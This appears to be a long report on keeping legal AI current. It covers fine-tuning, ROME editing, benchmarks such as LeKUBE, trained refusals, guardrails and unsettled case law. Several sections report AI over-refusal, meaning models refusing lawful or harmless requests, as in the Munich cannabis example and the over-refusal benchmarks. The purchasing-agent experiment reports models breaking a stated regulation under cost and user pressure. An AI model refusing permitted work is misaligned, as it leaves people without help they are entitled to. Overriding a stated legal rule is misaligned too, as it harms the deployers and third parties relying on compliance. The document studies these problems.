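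A cheaper option is to freeze the model and train a small module attached to it. The best-known kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A layer of a model multiplies its input by a large matrix of weights, W. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 percent as many as W. A higher rank lets the module learn more but gives it more numbers to train. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of question answering on statutes, used a rank of 256 throughout a model with 8 billion parameters but a rank of 16 in only some layers of a model four times that size. Other modules, usually called adapters, are small extra layers inserted into the model. A developer can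 remove or replace any of these modules without changing the underlying model.

### How ROME edits a single fact

Model editing changes the stored fact directly. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL sentences to complete, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is "Seattle". They scrambled the model's representation of the subject, which made the right answer less likely, and then restored one internal state at a time. Restoring states in the middle layers, at the end of the subject's name, did much to recover the right answer.

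Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one weight matrix, W, in these layers as a memory. The matrix takes a key, k, that represents the subject and returns a value, Wk, that represents the information retrieved about it. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME takes three steps.

1. It computes the subject's key, k\*, by running the name through the model after 50 short random texts and averaging the results.
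2. It searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be.
3. It changes W so that k\* returns v\*:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The difference v\* − Wk\* is the correction that the memory needs. C describes which keys commonly occur, and the researchers estimated it from Wikipedia text. Multiplying the formula out gives the edit's effect on any other key, k:

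Ŵk = Wk + s(k)(v\* − Wk\*), where s(k) = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The edited subject has an s of 1 and gets the whole correction, while an unrelated subject should have an s close to zero. But if another subject has an s of 0.3, its value moves by 30 percent of the correction, even though nothing about it has changed. This could be a problem for statutes, because neighbouring sections have almost the same name and their keys may overlap.

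In a standard test of 10,000 short facts, a model edited with ROME produced the new fact 99.8 percent of the time. After ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, it did so 99.6 percent of the time, so inserting one short fact was easy with either method.

### LeKUBE: 180 invented amendments

*LeKUBE* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2024) tested these methods on law. Annotators from Chinese law schools rewrote 180 articles of the Criminal Law and the Civil Code, for example by changing a penalty or the conduct a rule covers. Because the annotators invented these amendments, no model could have learned them in training. For each article, they also wrote a multiple-choice question about a case, and the amendment changes the correct answer.

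The benchmark tests five properties of an update:

- Accuracy: can the model recite the new article from its number, and name the article from its text?
- Generality: can it recognise what has changed, and apply the new rule to a case?
- Locality: does it still know 60 articles that nobody changed?
- Scalability: does the update work as well for all nine amended chapters as for one?
- Retainability: do early updates survive later ones?

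The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for four Chinese models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, and the training times for one of them, Baichuan2. Self-Edit has the model write questions and answers about each new article and then fine-tunes it on them. Knowledge Neurons looks for individual neurons tied to a fact and changes them.

| Method | Recite article | Name article | Recognise change | Apply to case | Training time |
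|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.6 | 27.5 | 57.1 | 37.1 | none |
| Right article in the prompt | 39.2 | 90.3 | 63.9 | 50.7 | none |
| Retrieval by shared words | 11.8 | 81.9 | 58.3 | 35.8 | none |
| Retrieval by meaning | 0.4 | 84.0 | 52.6 | 35.3 | none |
| Full fine-tuning | 66.0 | 25.1 | 61.1 | 31.1 | 30 min |
| LoRA | 0.7 | 26.8 | 56.8 | 36.4 | 15 min |
| Self-Edit | 73.2 | 13.5 | 51.9 | 38.6 | 174 min |
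| Knowledge Neurons | 0.6 | 27.2 | 57.2 | 36.9 | 49 min |
| ROME | 1.1 | 1.4 | 15.9 | 9.7 | 57 min |

Full fine-tuning and Self-Edit taught most of the models to recite the new articles, but often in only one direction. After full fine-tuning, ChatGLM3 could recite 93 percent of the amended articles when given their numbers, but could name only 7 percent of them when given their text. Learning the wording also did little to improve the models' answers to case questions. After full fine-tuning, ChatLaw got every case question wrong, while the other three models averaged 41.5 percent, compared with 40.4 percent before the update.

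ROME damaged three of the four models so badly that they no longer named any article when asked which one a text came from. The damage grew with the number of edits. Baichuan2 answered 36 percent of the case questions correctly when the researchers edited one chapter at a time, and none when they edited all nine. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the original ROME breaks down under repeated edits in general, and that later researchers produced a repaired version, r-ROME. Wang and colleagues did not test r-ROME.

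LoRA left the models almost unchanged. This result probably understates what LoRA can do, because the researchers used the same learning rate as for full fine-tuning, and developers usually choose a much higher one for LoRA.

The two retrieval methods also failed to improve the case answers, largely because they returned the wrong text. Supplying the right article did improve the answers. The database held 110,750 documents, including the old and new versions of every amended article, and the software had no date filter. On the recitation task, the search by shared words found the right document about half the time, and the search by meaning never did.

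The researchers also checked the 60 untouched articles. Retrieval did best, since it doesn't change the model, and LoRA did less damage than full fine-tuning. ROME and Self-Edit did a lot of damage. All four models are now old, and a current one would surely answer more of the case questions when given the right article.

### Why a statute is harder to edit than a fact

In CounterFact, a standard set of facts for testing editing methods, the new answer averages 6.66 English characters, about the length of "Seattle". An article of China's Criminal Law averages 135.63 Chinese characters, each of which carries more meaning than an English letter. The editing method ROME has to make a single value produce the whole article, with its conditions, exceptions and penalties in the right order.

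To answer a legal question, a model must also compare the conditions in an article of law with the facts of a case, whereas a fact such as a city's name is usually the answer itself. As with automatic consolidation, a single wrong figure can spoil an otherwise exact text.

### Training in order of time

Much legal change is gradual, as courts extend old concepts to new situations. In *ChronosLex*, Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024) studied how to keep a model up to date with gradual change. Their models sorted British and EU legislation by topic, and human rights cases by the articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that applicants invoked or the court found violated.

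They first compared models trained on the older half of the documents with models trained on the newer half. The models trained on the newer half did better on later documents in all six datasets. For EU legislation with 21 topics, the score rose from 59.2 to 64.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and completeness. Training on both halves raised it to 67.7, so the older documents still helped.

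Developers usually shuffle training documents. ChronosLex instead trains models on documents in chronological order, one period at a time. This beat shuffled training on three of six datasets when the researchers tested the models on a single later period. It did so on only two when they repeated the test over many successive periods, because the models adapted too closely to the most recent documents.

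Several countermeasures helped. One mixes some older documents into each round of training, and another penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier periods. LoRA and adapters put the new learning into separate modules. In the repeated test on EU legislation with 127 topics, shuffled training scored 35.6 and training in order of time scored 34.6, while adding LoRA to the latter raised the score to 40.4. The countermeasures generally beat both kinds of ordinary training. Santosh and colleagues claim that every countermeasure did so on every measure, but their figures for one human rights dataset include small exceptions.

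These models chose labels and did not have to state a rule, so the results don't show that they would get an amendment right. The researchers tested them only on later documents because they saw little practical need for good performance on past data. That may be true for sorting new legislation, but courts still decide cases about past events.

### LexTempus: a new expert when the law shifts

*LexTempus* (Santosh and Vuong, 2025) applied the same idea to a model that writes text. It froze GPT-2 and attached an adapter, called an expert, which learned from judgments of the European Court of Human Rights or the EU's Court of Justice in date order. The software tracked perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. When perplexity departed sharply from its recent level, the software started a new expert from a copy of the current one's weights and stopped training the old one.

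To continue a text, LexTempus does not pick one expert by date. It measures the distance, d, between the text and the material that each expert learned from. It then averages the weights of all the experts, giving expert i the share

wᵢ = (1/dᵢ) / Σⱼ(1/dⱼ)

With two experts at distances of 2 and 6, the nearer one counts for 75 percent and the other for 25 percent.

The table compares LexTempus with three other methods. Lower perplexity is better. The last column scores how consistent the models' paragraphs were with the real ones in 750 later human rights judgments.

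| Method | Perplexity, human rights court | Perplexity, EU court | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 3.22 | 5.28 | 41.5 |
| One adapter | 2.53 | 4.72 | 59.2 |
| LexTempus | 2.46 | 4.65 | 65.3 |
| Replay favouring recent judgments | 2.45 | 4.63 | 69.5 |

Most of the gain in perplexity over full fine-tuning came with the first adapter. Replay, which retrains the whole model on a mix of new and stored judgments, did slightly better than LexTempus on all three measures. But LexTempus trains only 0.8 percent as many parameters and doesn't need to keep old judgments, while replay needs 30 percent more training data.

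Santosh and Vuong argue that replay can lead a model to rely on abandoned precedents. When the models wrote about *L. v. Lithuania*, a case on the legal recognition of a transgender person's gender, LexTempus relied on a 2002 decision that departed from the court's earlier rulings, while the replay model relied on one of those earlier rulings, from 1990. The paper gives two such examples but doesn't count how often either model relies on abandoned precedents. The researchers chose GPT-2 because its original training included little law, so that any improvement would come from their method. The results may not carry over to models already trained on a lot of law.

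### One amendment, worked through

An amendment to section 574b of the German Civil Code has allowed tenants to object by email since 1 January 2025. To train this change into a model correctly, a provider has to change some of the model's answers and leave others unchanged.

| Question | Answer from the old model | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can a tenant object by email in February 2025? | No | Yes |
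| Was an objection emailed in December 2024 valid? | No | No, because the old text governs it |
| Was a 2023 judgment right to reject an emailed objection? | Yes | Yes, but it is no guide to objections made since 2025 |
| Which form should a landlord mention when telling a tenant how to object? | Writing | Text form |
| Can a landlord terminate a lease by email? | No | No |
| What is "text form"? | A readable declaration on a durable medium that names the person making it | The same |

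Section 568 requires the landlord to inform the tenant and refers to section 574b. The wording of section 568 hasn't changed, but because section 574b has, the landlord must now tell the tenant something different. An update containing only the new text of section 574b could miss this. Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) measured the same weakness with general facts in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*. After being edited with ROME and with fine-tuning, models did up to 24 percent worse on facts that follow from the edited fact than on the edited fact itself.

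An update can also change answers that should stay the same. Section 568 still requires a landlord's termination of a lease to be in writing, with a handwritten signature. A model trained on many examples showing that email is now enough for tenants may apply the same rule to landlords.

The email of December 2024 is the hardest case for ROME. The method averages the subject's key over random texts so that the edit will work in any context. GPT-type models also process text from left to right, so the key for "section 574b" can't reflect a date that comes later in the question. The edited layer therefore supplies much the same value for a question about December 2024 as for one about February 2025. A developer could insert both rules with their dates, but that would make the new text even longer.

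Fine-tuning is more flexible, because the training examples can include both versions of the law and questions about dates before and after 1 January, but the methods that Wang and colleagues tested trained only on the new text. LexTempus keeps its older experts, and Prior and colleagues suggest that it can reuse them for historical cases. However, it weights the experts by text similarity, so two questions that differ only in the month would get almost the same mixture.

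*TiMoE* (2025) trains separate models from scratch on two-year slices of general text, then switches off every model trained on text from after the question's date. If that is the date of the facts, the system can't apply a later amendment to them by mistake, but it also loses later judgments that reinterpret the old rule. This sets k, the date of knowledge, to f, the date of the facts, in the earlier function V(p, f, k).

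### How these methods compare with retrieval

In Wang and colleagues' tests, putting the right article in the prompt worked better than every change to the weights on all tasks except reciting the article. The German tests of date-filtered retrieval described earlier support the same conclusion. A more recent benchmark, *LawShift* (2025), covers 31 types of statutory change and still found significant limitations in five leading systems that predict judgments. According to *TW-LegalBench* (2026), their reasoning fell back on outdated concepts from training.

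A single update takes little computing time. LoRA took 15 minutes for 180 articles on two graphics processors, and ROME took almost an hour on four. Retrieval needed no training but slowed the answers. Baichuan2 took about 5 seconds per case question with the search by shared words, compared with 0.7 seconds without retrieval. Repeating the updates is the larger burden. *GAIus* (2025), a paper on a legal assistant, estimates that a model covering a large body of legislation might need fine-tuning every few days. After each round, the provider would also have to check that the model still knew the rest of the law.

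*Cloud and On-Premises Deployment of Uzbek Legal RAG via Targeted Retriever Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how a team in Uzbekistan reached a similar conclusion after trying to fine-tune an open model on legal questions and giving up. Training examples without the statutory passages would have been shorter, but they would also have taught the model to answer without looking at the law. The paper calls legal knowledge stored in weights "stale on arrival". The team instead fine-tuned the small model that runs the search, which raised the share of queries with a correct passage in the top five results from 87.6 to 91.6 percent. An amendment doesn't make this training obsolete, because the search model has learned how to find provisions, not what they say.

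Retrieval also makes answers easier to trace, because a lawyer can open the retrieved version of the law and check its dates. When a model answers from its weights, it predicts the citation along with the rest of the text, and nobody can look up which document the answer came from. A provider can record which adapter was active and what data it was trained on, but these records don't link a particular sentence in an answer to a particular version of the law.

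Santosh and Vuong defend continued training for case law, where a rule may develop over many judgments and no single document answers the question. A model that has learned from the whole series might follow that development better, although their experiments measured how well it predicts and imitates judgments, not whether its legal conclusions are right. Prior and colleagues point out that ChronosLex and LexTempus can adapt only after a change has appeared in their training text, so training on judgments has to wait until judgments reflect the change. When the tenant wanted to object by email in February 2025, the text of the amendment was already available, but courts had had hardly any time to write about it.

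## What happens when a trained refusal outlives the law behind it?

A model can learn the new text of a law and still refuse to help someone who relies on it. Germany's Cannabis Act took effect on 1 April 2024 and allowed adults to grow up to three cannabis plants at home. Suppose a woman in Munich asked a chatbot that summer how often to water hers. The chatbot might have refused because its provider had trained it not to answer questions about growing drugs, even if it could describe the Act correctly. Conversely, when a law forbids something new, a model may go on helping with it because nobody has trained it to refuse.

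### How developers train a refusal

Developers teach refusals in post-training. In the older approach, they showed the model many requests, each paired with the desired response, either full help or a refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method, deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its o1 and o3 models. This method starts from a written policy for each category of sensitive request, such as privacy or "illicit wrongdoing".

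1. Software adds the policy to a user's request and tells a model to consult it.
2. The model reasons about the policy and answers. A second model, which also has the policy, discards unsafe answers.
3. Developers take the policy out again and train the model on the bare request, the reasoning and the answer.
4. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the behaviour.

Because of the third step, the finished model works without being given the policy text. In one of the paper's examples, o3 recites a line about weapons from memory and concludes that it must refuse. Like a recited statute, that line can be out of date, because editing the company's document doesn't change what the model remembers.

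A refusal also depends on how the request is worded. When a user asked in a neutral technical tone how to set off a firework compound from a distance, o3 answered in full. It refused when the same request was worded slightly more suspiciously. This is only one pair of prompts, but it is what one would expect from a habit learned from examples.

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward in the last step. One score, s, measures how well an answer keeps to the policy, and another, h, measures how helpful it is. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is

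r = h × s

An answer that seriously breaks the policy earns nothing, however helpful it is. A safe partial answer with a helpfulness of 0.6 earns 0.6, and a curt refusal with a helpfulness of 0.1 earns 0.1, so the model learns to help as far as the policy allows. The law affects the reward only if the policy's writers take it into account.

### Illegality, harm and company policy

Providers train refusals for different reasons:

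- **Illegality.** The conduct breaks the law, and the provider has no other objection. Growing three cannabis plants in Germany before April 2024 could be an example.
- **Harm.** The provider would refuse whatever the law says. A model shouldn't explain how to make a nerve agent even in a country that has forgotten to ban it.
- **Company policy.** The provider has its own reasons, as when it stops a homework app from writing erotic stories that adults may lawfully read.

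When the law changes, only refusals based on illegality should change with it. In practice, illegality overlaps with other reasons for refusing. A provider may have refused questions about cannabis both because growing it was a crime and because it can harm teenagers, and the second reason still applies after the German reform.

A model's explanation for a refusal is a poor guide to what caused it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified the reasons models gave when they refused. Most were ethical, including in 92 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's refusals, and only 6 percent of responses cited policy. GPT-4o, an older model, gave no reason in 92 percent of its refusals. A provider therefore can't find refusals that rest on a repealed law just by searching old conversations for mentions of that law.

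The provider's written policies are a better place to look, although their headings can mislead. OpenAI's policy on "illicit wrongdoing" used to depend on whether the user wanted advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues explain that it now depends on whether the answer would make harmful action materially easier, so the model may describe car thieves' well-known methods in broad terms. Someone at the company still has to decide whether growing cannabis counts as wrongdoing for a user in Munich.

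### A new permission and a new ban

The German reform let adults carry up to 25 grams of cannabis in public, but selling it remained a crime. A model that keeps up with the law should therefore help the woman in Munich water her plants but refuse to help her sell the harvest. A model trained only to be more permissive about cannabis could wrongly help with the sale too.

California has let adults grow up to six cannabis plants at home since November 2016, while Idaho prohibits it. Without the user's location, a model will treat identical requests from Los Angeles and Boise alike. It could prompt the user for their state or make its answer conditional on it.

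The law can also become stricter. From 2 December 2026, the EU will ban AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. A provider that already blocks such images as harmful has little to change, but one that blocked only what the law prohibited has to add a refusal, and its system will keep producing the images until it does. Complaints are less likely to reveal this mistake quickly, because a user notices a wrongful refusal at once, but the person in a fake intimate image may not learn of it for months.

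Adding this refusal takes more than a stricter nudity filter. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of image filters, lists seven nudity policies for settings such as social media, museums and lingerie shops. Their rules depend on features such as exposed body parts, swimwear and artistic context. The new ban requires knowing whether the person in the picture agreed to it. None of the seven policies uses that information, and a filter can't get it from the image.

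### What over-refusal tests measure

Researchers call it over-refusal when a model refuses a request it should have answered. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) summarises the standard tests. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and OR-Bench has 80,000. Across the 32 models tested on OR-Bench, the correlation between how safe a model was and how often it over-refused was 0.89.

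The problem persists in newer kinds of models. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that process audio, and Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8 percent of harmless requests. All the models refused less when they also received a written description of the background. But *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that some explanations increase refusals. It tested four small open models of the kind that a court or law firm might run on its own computers. They refused harmless requests more often when the user claimed a professional authority that they couldn't verify, though the effect was much weaker in German than in French. Adding "this is legal here now" might also increase refusals, but the study tested claims about who the user was, not about the law.

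Pattison and colleagues studied requests for help breaking rules that are unjust, absurd, unfairly applied or imposed by someone without the authority to do so. An AI model wrote 1,290 requests, including some about good rules for comparison. The researchers gave them to 18 versions of models from seven families, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6. The models failed to help with 75.4 percent of the requests about bad rules. This figure includes sympathetic answers that suggested a lawful alternative.

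The models helped people get around bad rules in 24.6 percent of cases and good rules in 4.2 percent, so they took some account of the rule's quality. Grok 4 was the most helpful, at 58 percent, but it also helped people get around good rules a third of the time. In 56.5 percent of refusals, the model discussed what was wrong with the rule. That share is probably too high, because human reviewers found that the AI judge credited models with such discussion too readily. Even so, a model's view of a rule seems only loosely connected to its decision to refuse.

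One could defend many of these refusals by arguing that a bad rule is still binding, but that argument fails once a legislature has repealed the rule. The study has a category for obsolete rules, but an obsolete rule may still be in force, and the study does not report that category separately in its main results.

None of these tests links a refusal to a dated change in the law, and no published benchmark appears to do so. Two other benchmarks come close. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026) alters a provision of Chinese environmental law, keeps the facts the same and checks whether the model changes its answer, but the answers concern penalties, not refusals. *BabelSafe* (2026) takes its safety rules from regulations and can add new ones easily, but it measures whether content fits the written rules, not whether a system's refusals follow the law over time.

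Such a benchmark could use the paired dates described earlier, with a user in Munich asking the same question in March 2024 and again in May. A third request, about selling the harvest, should get a refusal in both months. Without this request, a model could score well by refusing less. Until someone runs such a test, nobody can say how often a model would refuse the woman in Munich.

### Retraining, or a policy to read

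A provider can rewrite its policy, generate new examples and retrain the model. This changes the trained refusal itself, but only the provider can do it, and the change usually reaches users with a new model. OpenAI's newer approach came with GPT-5, while o3 kept its refusal training. Retraining for each legal change in each country would also bring the cost and side effects described in the previous section.

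The alternative is to supply the policy when the system runs. Many services use a filter, often called a guardrail, to check requests to the main model and its answers. *SafePyramid* (2026) notes that well-known filters such as Llama Guard are trained on a fixed list of risk categories, which makes them less suited to policies that weren't in their training. Newer filters take a written policy as input with each check. *SingGuard* (2026), for example, has more than 80 types of risk by default, but an operator can narrow the list or add rules without retraining the filter.

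A filter won't necessarily follow the policy it is given. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran the closest thing to a repeal test in *LPG*. They took conversations that broke a rule in the supplied list, deleted only that rule and asked for a new verdict, which should have been "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, gave that verdict in 64 percent of cases, or 82 percent when allowed to reason first. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers built to apply written policies, usually kept enforcing the deleted rule and gave the correct verdict in only 36 percent of cases.

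When the researchers deleted the entire list, all three systems judged almost everything safe. A filter may therefore not enforce a new ban until someone writes it down. The experiment tested the effect of leaving rules out. An operator could instead expressly state that something is now permitted, which might work better.

Song and colleagues tested filters on 265 images under changing policies. For instance, a family platform's policy blocks a picture of a cannabis plant, while a policy for places where cannabis is legal allows it. A filter earned credit only if it was right under both policies, so one that always blocked the picture scored zero. The best existing model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 50.6 out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored 45.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.8 and Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6. A small model the researchers trained on such pairs scored 72.1 and did almost as well on policies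 it hadn't seen. Training can therefore make a filter more responsive to the policy it is given, but it can't keep that policy up to date.

The policy text can also go out of date. The researchers' cannabis policy gives Canada, Thailand and California as examples of permissive places and treats cannabis there as an ordinary legal product. But Thailand has required a prescription to buy cannabis flower since June 2025, so a filter that followed this policy perfectly would apply outdated Thai law.

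### A rule in the system prompt

A deployer that can't retrain the model or replace its filter can still write local rules into the system prompt. It might tell the model that users in Germany may grow up to three cannabis plants but may not sell them. The deployer needs a reliable way to tell where each user is, and someone has to review the prompt when the law changes. A later section covers who may make such changes.

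In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested how well models obey a law stated in this way. Twelve models played a company's purchasing assistant and were told to watch costs. The system prompt also mentioned a state environmental regulation on purchases above $1,000. An employee wanted toner cartridges. The two suppliers with the required environmental certificate charged $5,200 and $5,800, while three others charged about $3,000 and delivered sooner.

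The researchers varied the wording of the rule and the threatened fine, and ran each combination 25 times. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5 percent for the worst model to 89.5 percent for the best. This range exaggerates how much the models differed in breaking the law, because one of the three wordings described the rule as not mandatory. The table shows the percentage of certified purchases under the other two wordings for five of the models.

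| Model | Command, no fine mentioned | Command, small fine unlikely | Neutral statement, no fine mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 19 |

Ten of the twelve models complied every time when given a plain command with no information about fines. Several complied much less often when given a neutral statement that the state had enacted a regulation. Mentioning a small fine also reduced compliance, apparently because some models compared the fine with the savings. A deployer who pastes a news item about a new ban and its penalties into the system prompt may therefore get worse results than one who writes a short command.

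Pressure from the user mattered even more. With the neutral wording and a small fine, no model complied with the law more than 9 percent of the time once the employee cited an urgent deadline. Adding an instruction to follow all laws regardless of the user's request restored full compliance in Qwen 3.5 Flash, but no other model got above 45 percent.

In 96 percent of the cases where the models chose an uncertified supplier, they mentioned the regulation in their explanation, so they had not overlooked it. As in the experiment with unjust rules, they could discuss a rule without acting accordingly. But the experiment simulated a purchase, used mostly open models, and gave them a strong incentive to save money. Okamoto and colleagues also tested only whether a stated restriction holds, not whether a stated permission can overcome a trained refusal, which is what the woman in Munich would need.

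### Should refusals lag behind the law?

One can object that refusals ought to change slowly. If a model wrongly refuses to discuss cannabis plants, the user can consult a gardening book. If it wrongly helps someone in Idaho, that person may face prosecution. Suppose p is the probability that the conduct is lawful for this user, C is the cost of helping when it is unlawful, and R is the cost of refusing when it is lawful. Helping has the lower expected cost only if

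p > C / (C + R)

If a wrong permission does nine times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the system should be more than 90 percent sure before it helps.

A change in the law may also be reversed. Thailand removed cannabis from its list of narcotics in June 2022 and restricted sales again three years later. A provider that had waited to update its model would have avoided retraining it twice.

This argument supports caution, but not a two-year delay. Anyone can confirm from the official gazette that the German Act is in force, which brings p close to 1 for a user known to be an adult in Germany. The remaining uncertainty is usually about where the user lives or how much they want to grow, and asking the user resolves this faster than waiting. The harm from wrong refusals also adds up when a model turns away thousands of people asking about something lawful.

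The same reasoning favours adding new bans quickly, since each day of delay risks a wrong permission. A provider could add a ban to its filter by the day it applies, but lift a refusal only after a lawyer has checked the new permission's limits and where it applies. Until then, the model can still give the woman in Munich the number of plants the Act allows and a link to the official text, even if it can't yet help her grow them.

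## What should an AI system do when the law is unsettled?

The woman in Munich can check the official gazette to confirm that the Cannabis Act is in force. Other questions have no official answer yet, because courts are still deciding whether a rule is valid or what it means. In January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order denying citizenship to many children born in the United States to mothers who were there unlawfully or temporarily. Federal courts soon blocked the order nationwide. In June 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed those blocks without ruling on whether the order was lawful, and a year later it held the order unlawful. A pregnant woman who asked a chatbot before that final ruling whether her child would be a citizen needed to know what the order said, which courts had blocked it and for whom, and what could still change.

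### Between valid and void

| Situation | What has happened | Can the government enforce the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Issued but not yet effective | The text is final, but its start date is in the future | Not yet |
| Enjoined | A court has ordered officials not to enforce the rule | Only against people the order doesn't protect |
| Injunction stayed | A higher court has suspended the injunction, wholly or in part | Yes, as far as the stay reaches |
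| Ruling on appeal | A higher court may reverse the decision | As the decision says, unless a court stays it |
| Split between appeal courts | Courts of equal rank disagree about the rule | It depends on the place |
| Precedent overruled | A court has abandoned the decision that stopped enforcement | Possibly, if the statute was never repealed |

Mitchell (2018), in *The Writ-of-Erasure Fallacy*, argues that American federal courts have no power to "strike down" a law, though journalists and judges often say they do. A court can decline to apply a statute or issue an injunction forbidding certain officials to enforce it, but the statute remains law until the legislature repeals it. Mitchell compares an injunction to a president's order not to enforce a law, which the next president can withdraw.

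The difference matters when a court overrules a precedent. In 1923 the Supreme Court held the District of Columbia's minimum wage law for women unconstitutional, and in 1937 it overruled that decision. In a 1937 opinion that Mitchell cites, the US Attorney General explained that a statute stays on the books even after a court holds it unconstitutional. The old law could therefore apply again without a new vote in Congress. Courts can also lift "permanent" injunctions, as the Supreme Court did in 1997 with one that had for 12 years kept New York City from sending public-school teachers into religious schools.

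A database that gave the minimum wage law an end date in 1923 would wrongly return nothing for 1938. It should instead store court orders separately from the law's text and record each order's dates and the people it covers.

A language model has probably learned the misleading shorthand, because even senior judges use it. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, criticises Chief Justice Roberts for writing that North Carolina's 2021 electoral maps would "again take effect" if the Court vacated an earlier judgment.

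An alternative to Mitchell's account is that an unconstitutional statute is void, meaning it never had legal force. The U.S. Supreme Court called such statutes "void" as early as 1803. The answer also depends on the country, since Germany's Federal Constitutional Court can declare a statute void for everyone.

### Whom an injunction protects

By 2025, federal judges were increasingly blocking policies for everyone, including people who had not sued. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), the US Supreme Court held 6–3 that these "universal" injunctions probably exceed the power Congress has given federal courts. An injunction may go no further than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. For example, a pregnant plaintiff has complete relief if the government can't apply the citizenship order challenged in the case to her child. Extending the injunction to other people's children would not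 make her relief more complete.

This limit concerns which people an injunction protects more than where it applies, since an ordinary injunction can protect a plaintiff anywhere in the country. But an injunction's scope can still be unclear. Several states had also sued, arguing that families move across state lines and that having different rules in different states would disrupt their benefit programmes. The Court left the lower courts to decide how much protection the states needed.

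Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, notes that all the justices accepted class actions as another route, in which a few people sue on behalf of a defined group. IBTimes UK's *14th Amendment Guarantees Birthright Protection as Supreme Court Crushes Trump Ban* (2026) reports that a judge in New Hampshire provisionally recognised a nationwide class of affected children and blocked Trump's order for them. The Supreme Court ruled on that case, *Trump v. Barbara*, on 30 June 2026. According to CBS News' *Supreme Court upholds birthright citizenship, striking down Trump's order*, five justices found that the order violated the Constitution, and a sixth found that it violated federal law.

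The answer "courts have blocked the order for everyone" was therefore right in May 2025 but wrong by the end of June. By then, a chatbot would have had to ask the woman whether she or an organisation she belonged to had sued.

A court ruling against a federal agency's rule may help more than the people who sued. The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action, and two lawyers, Sridharan and Cordova, argue that this means "erasure" of the rule. The Supreme Court expressly left this question open in *CASA* (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Until the Court answers it, an AI system shouldn't assume that such a ruling helps only the people who sued.

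### Acting before the appeal is over

Someone who relies on an injunction may face penalties if a higher court later lifts it. The U.S. Supreme Court justices debated this risk in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982). MITE wanted to take over Chicago Rivet & Machine, and an Illinois statute required it to register its offer with the state first. On 2 February 1979, a federal judge temporarily barred the Illinois Secretary of State from enforcing the statute against MITE. Three days later, MITE published its offer in the *Wall Street Journal* without registering. MITE later gave up the takeover, but the Secretary said he would seek civil and criminal penalties if he won his appeal.

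Justice Stevens thought the injunction gave MITE no immunity. It restrained one official while it lasted, and Illinois law allowed others to enforce the statute. A state court might accept the injunction as a defence, but no federal rule required it to. In his view, federal judges have no power to excuse people from a valid state law, even if they mistakenly believe it is invalid.

Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, would have presumed that an injunction permanently protects the plaintiff from penalties for what it does under the order, unless the order says otherwise. People gain little from protection that a later ruling can take away retroactively, and MITE had said it would not make its takeover offer without an injunction. If plaintiffs feared later penalties, fewer would challenge doubtful statutes. Marshall thought the state would lose little, because it could still prosecute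 everyone else, as well as MITE for anything it did before or after the injunction. He would also have let the state undo a completed takeover.

The majority left the question to the state courts. It then held the Illinois statute unconstitutional, so MITE never faced the penalties. Scholars still disagree about whether Marshall or Stevens was right. Marshall's argument from reliance seems fairer to a company that asked a court before acting, but Stevens's opinion describes a risk that a careful adviser can't ignore while the question is open.

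An AI system should tell a company in MITE's position that a court has blocked the statute, which officials the injunction binds, and who else can enforce the statute. It should also say whether an appeal is pending and whether the injunction mentions later penalties. Mitchell lists possible defences if the injunction is later lifted, including an expired time limit for prosecution and reliance on the court's opinion, but none applies automatically.

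### Rules for deciding

An AI system that only gives advice can describe a disagreement between courts and let the user decide, but an AI agent acting for the user has to either file a form or leave it unfiled. If there is a deadline, waiting past it amounts to not filing. The agent could follow one of several rules to decide.

An AI system could follow the court whose decisions bind the place where the user acts. In the US federal system, a court of appeals binds the trial courts in its region, while one trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges. This rule is easy to check, but it doesn't help where the binding court hasn't ruled. It also doesn't account for the chance that a higher court will reverse the decision, and a reversal usually applies to past events too.

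The agent could instead predict what the courts will eventually hold. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, argued in 1897 that a legal duty is simply a prediction that a court will make someone suffer for doing or failing to do something. An agent that predicts rulings can take a pending appeal into account. But if it always acts on the more likely outcome, it will treat a 51 percent chance that an action is lawful the same as a 99 percent chance.

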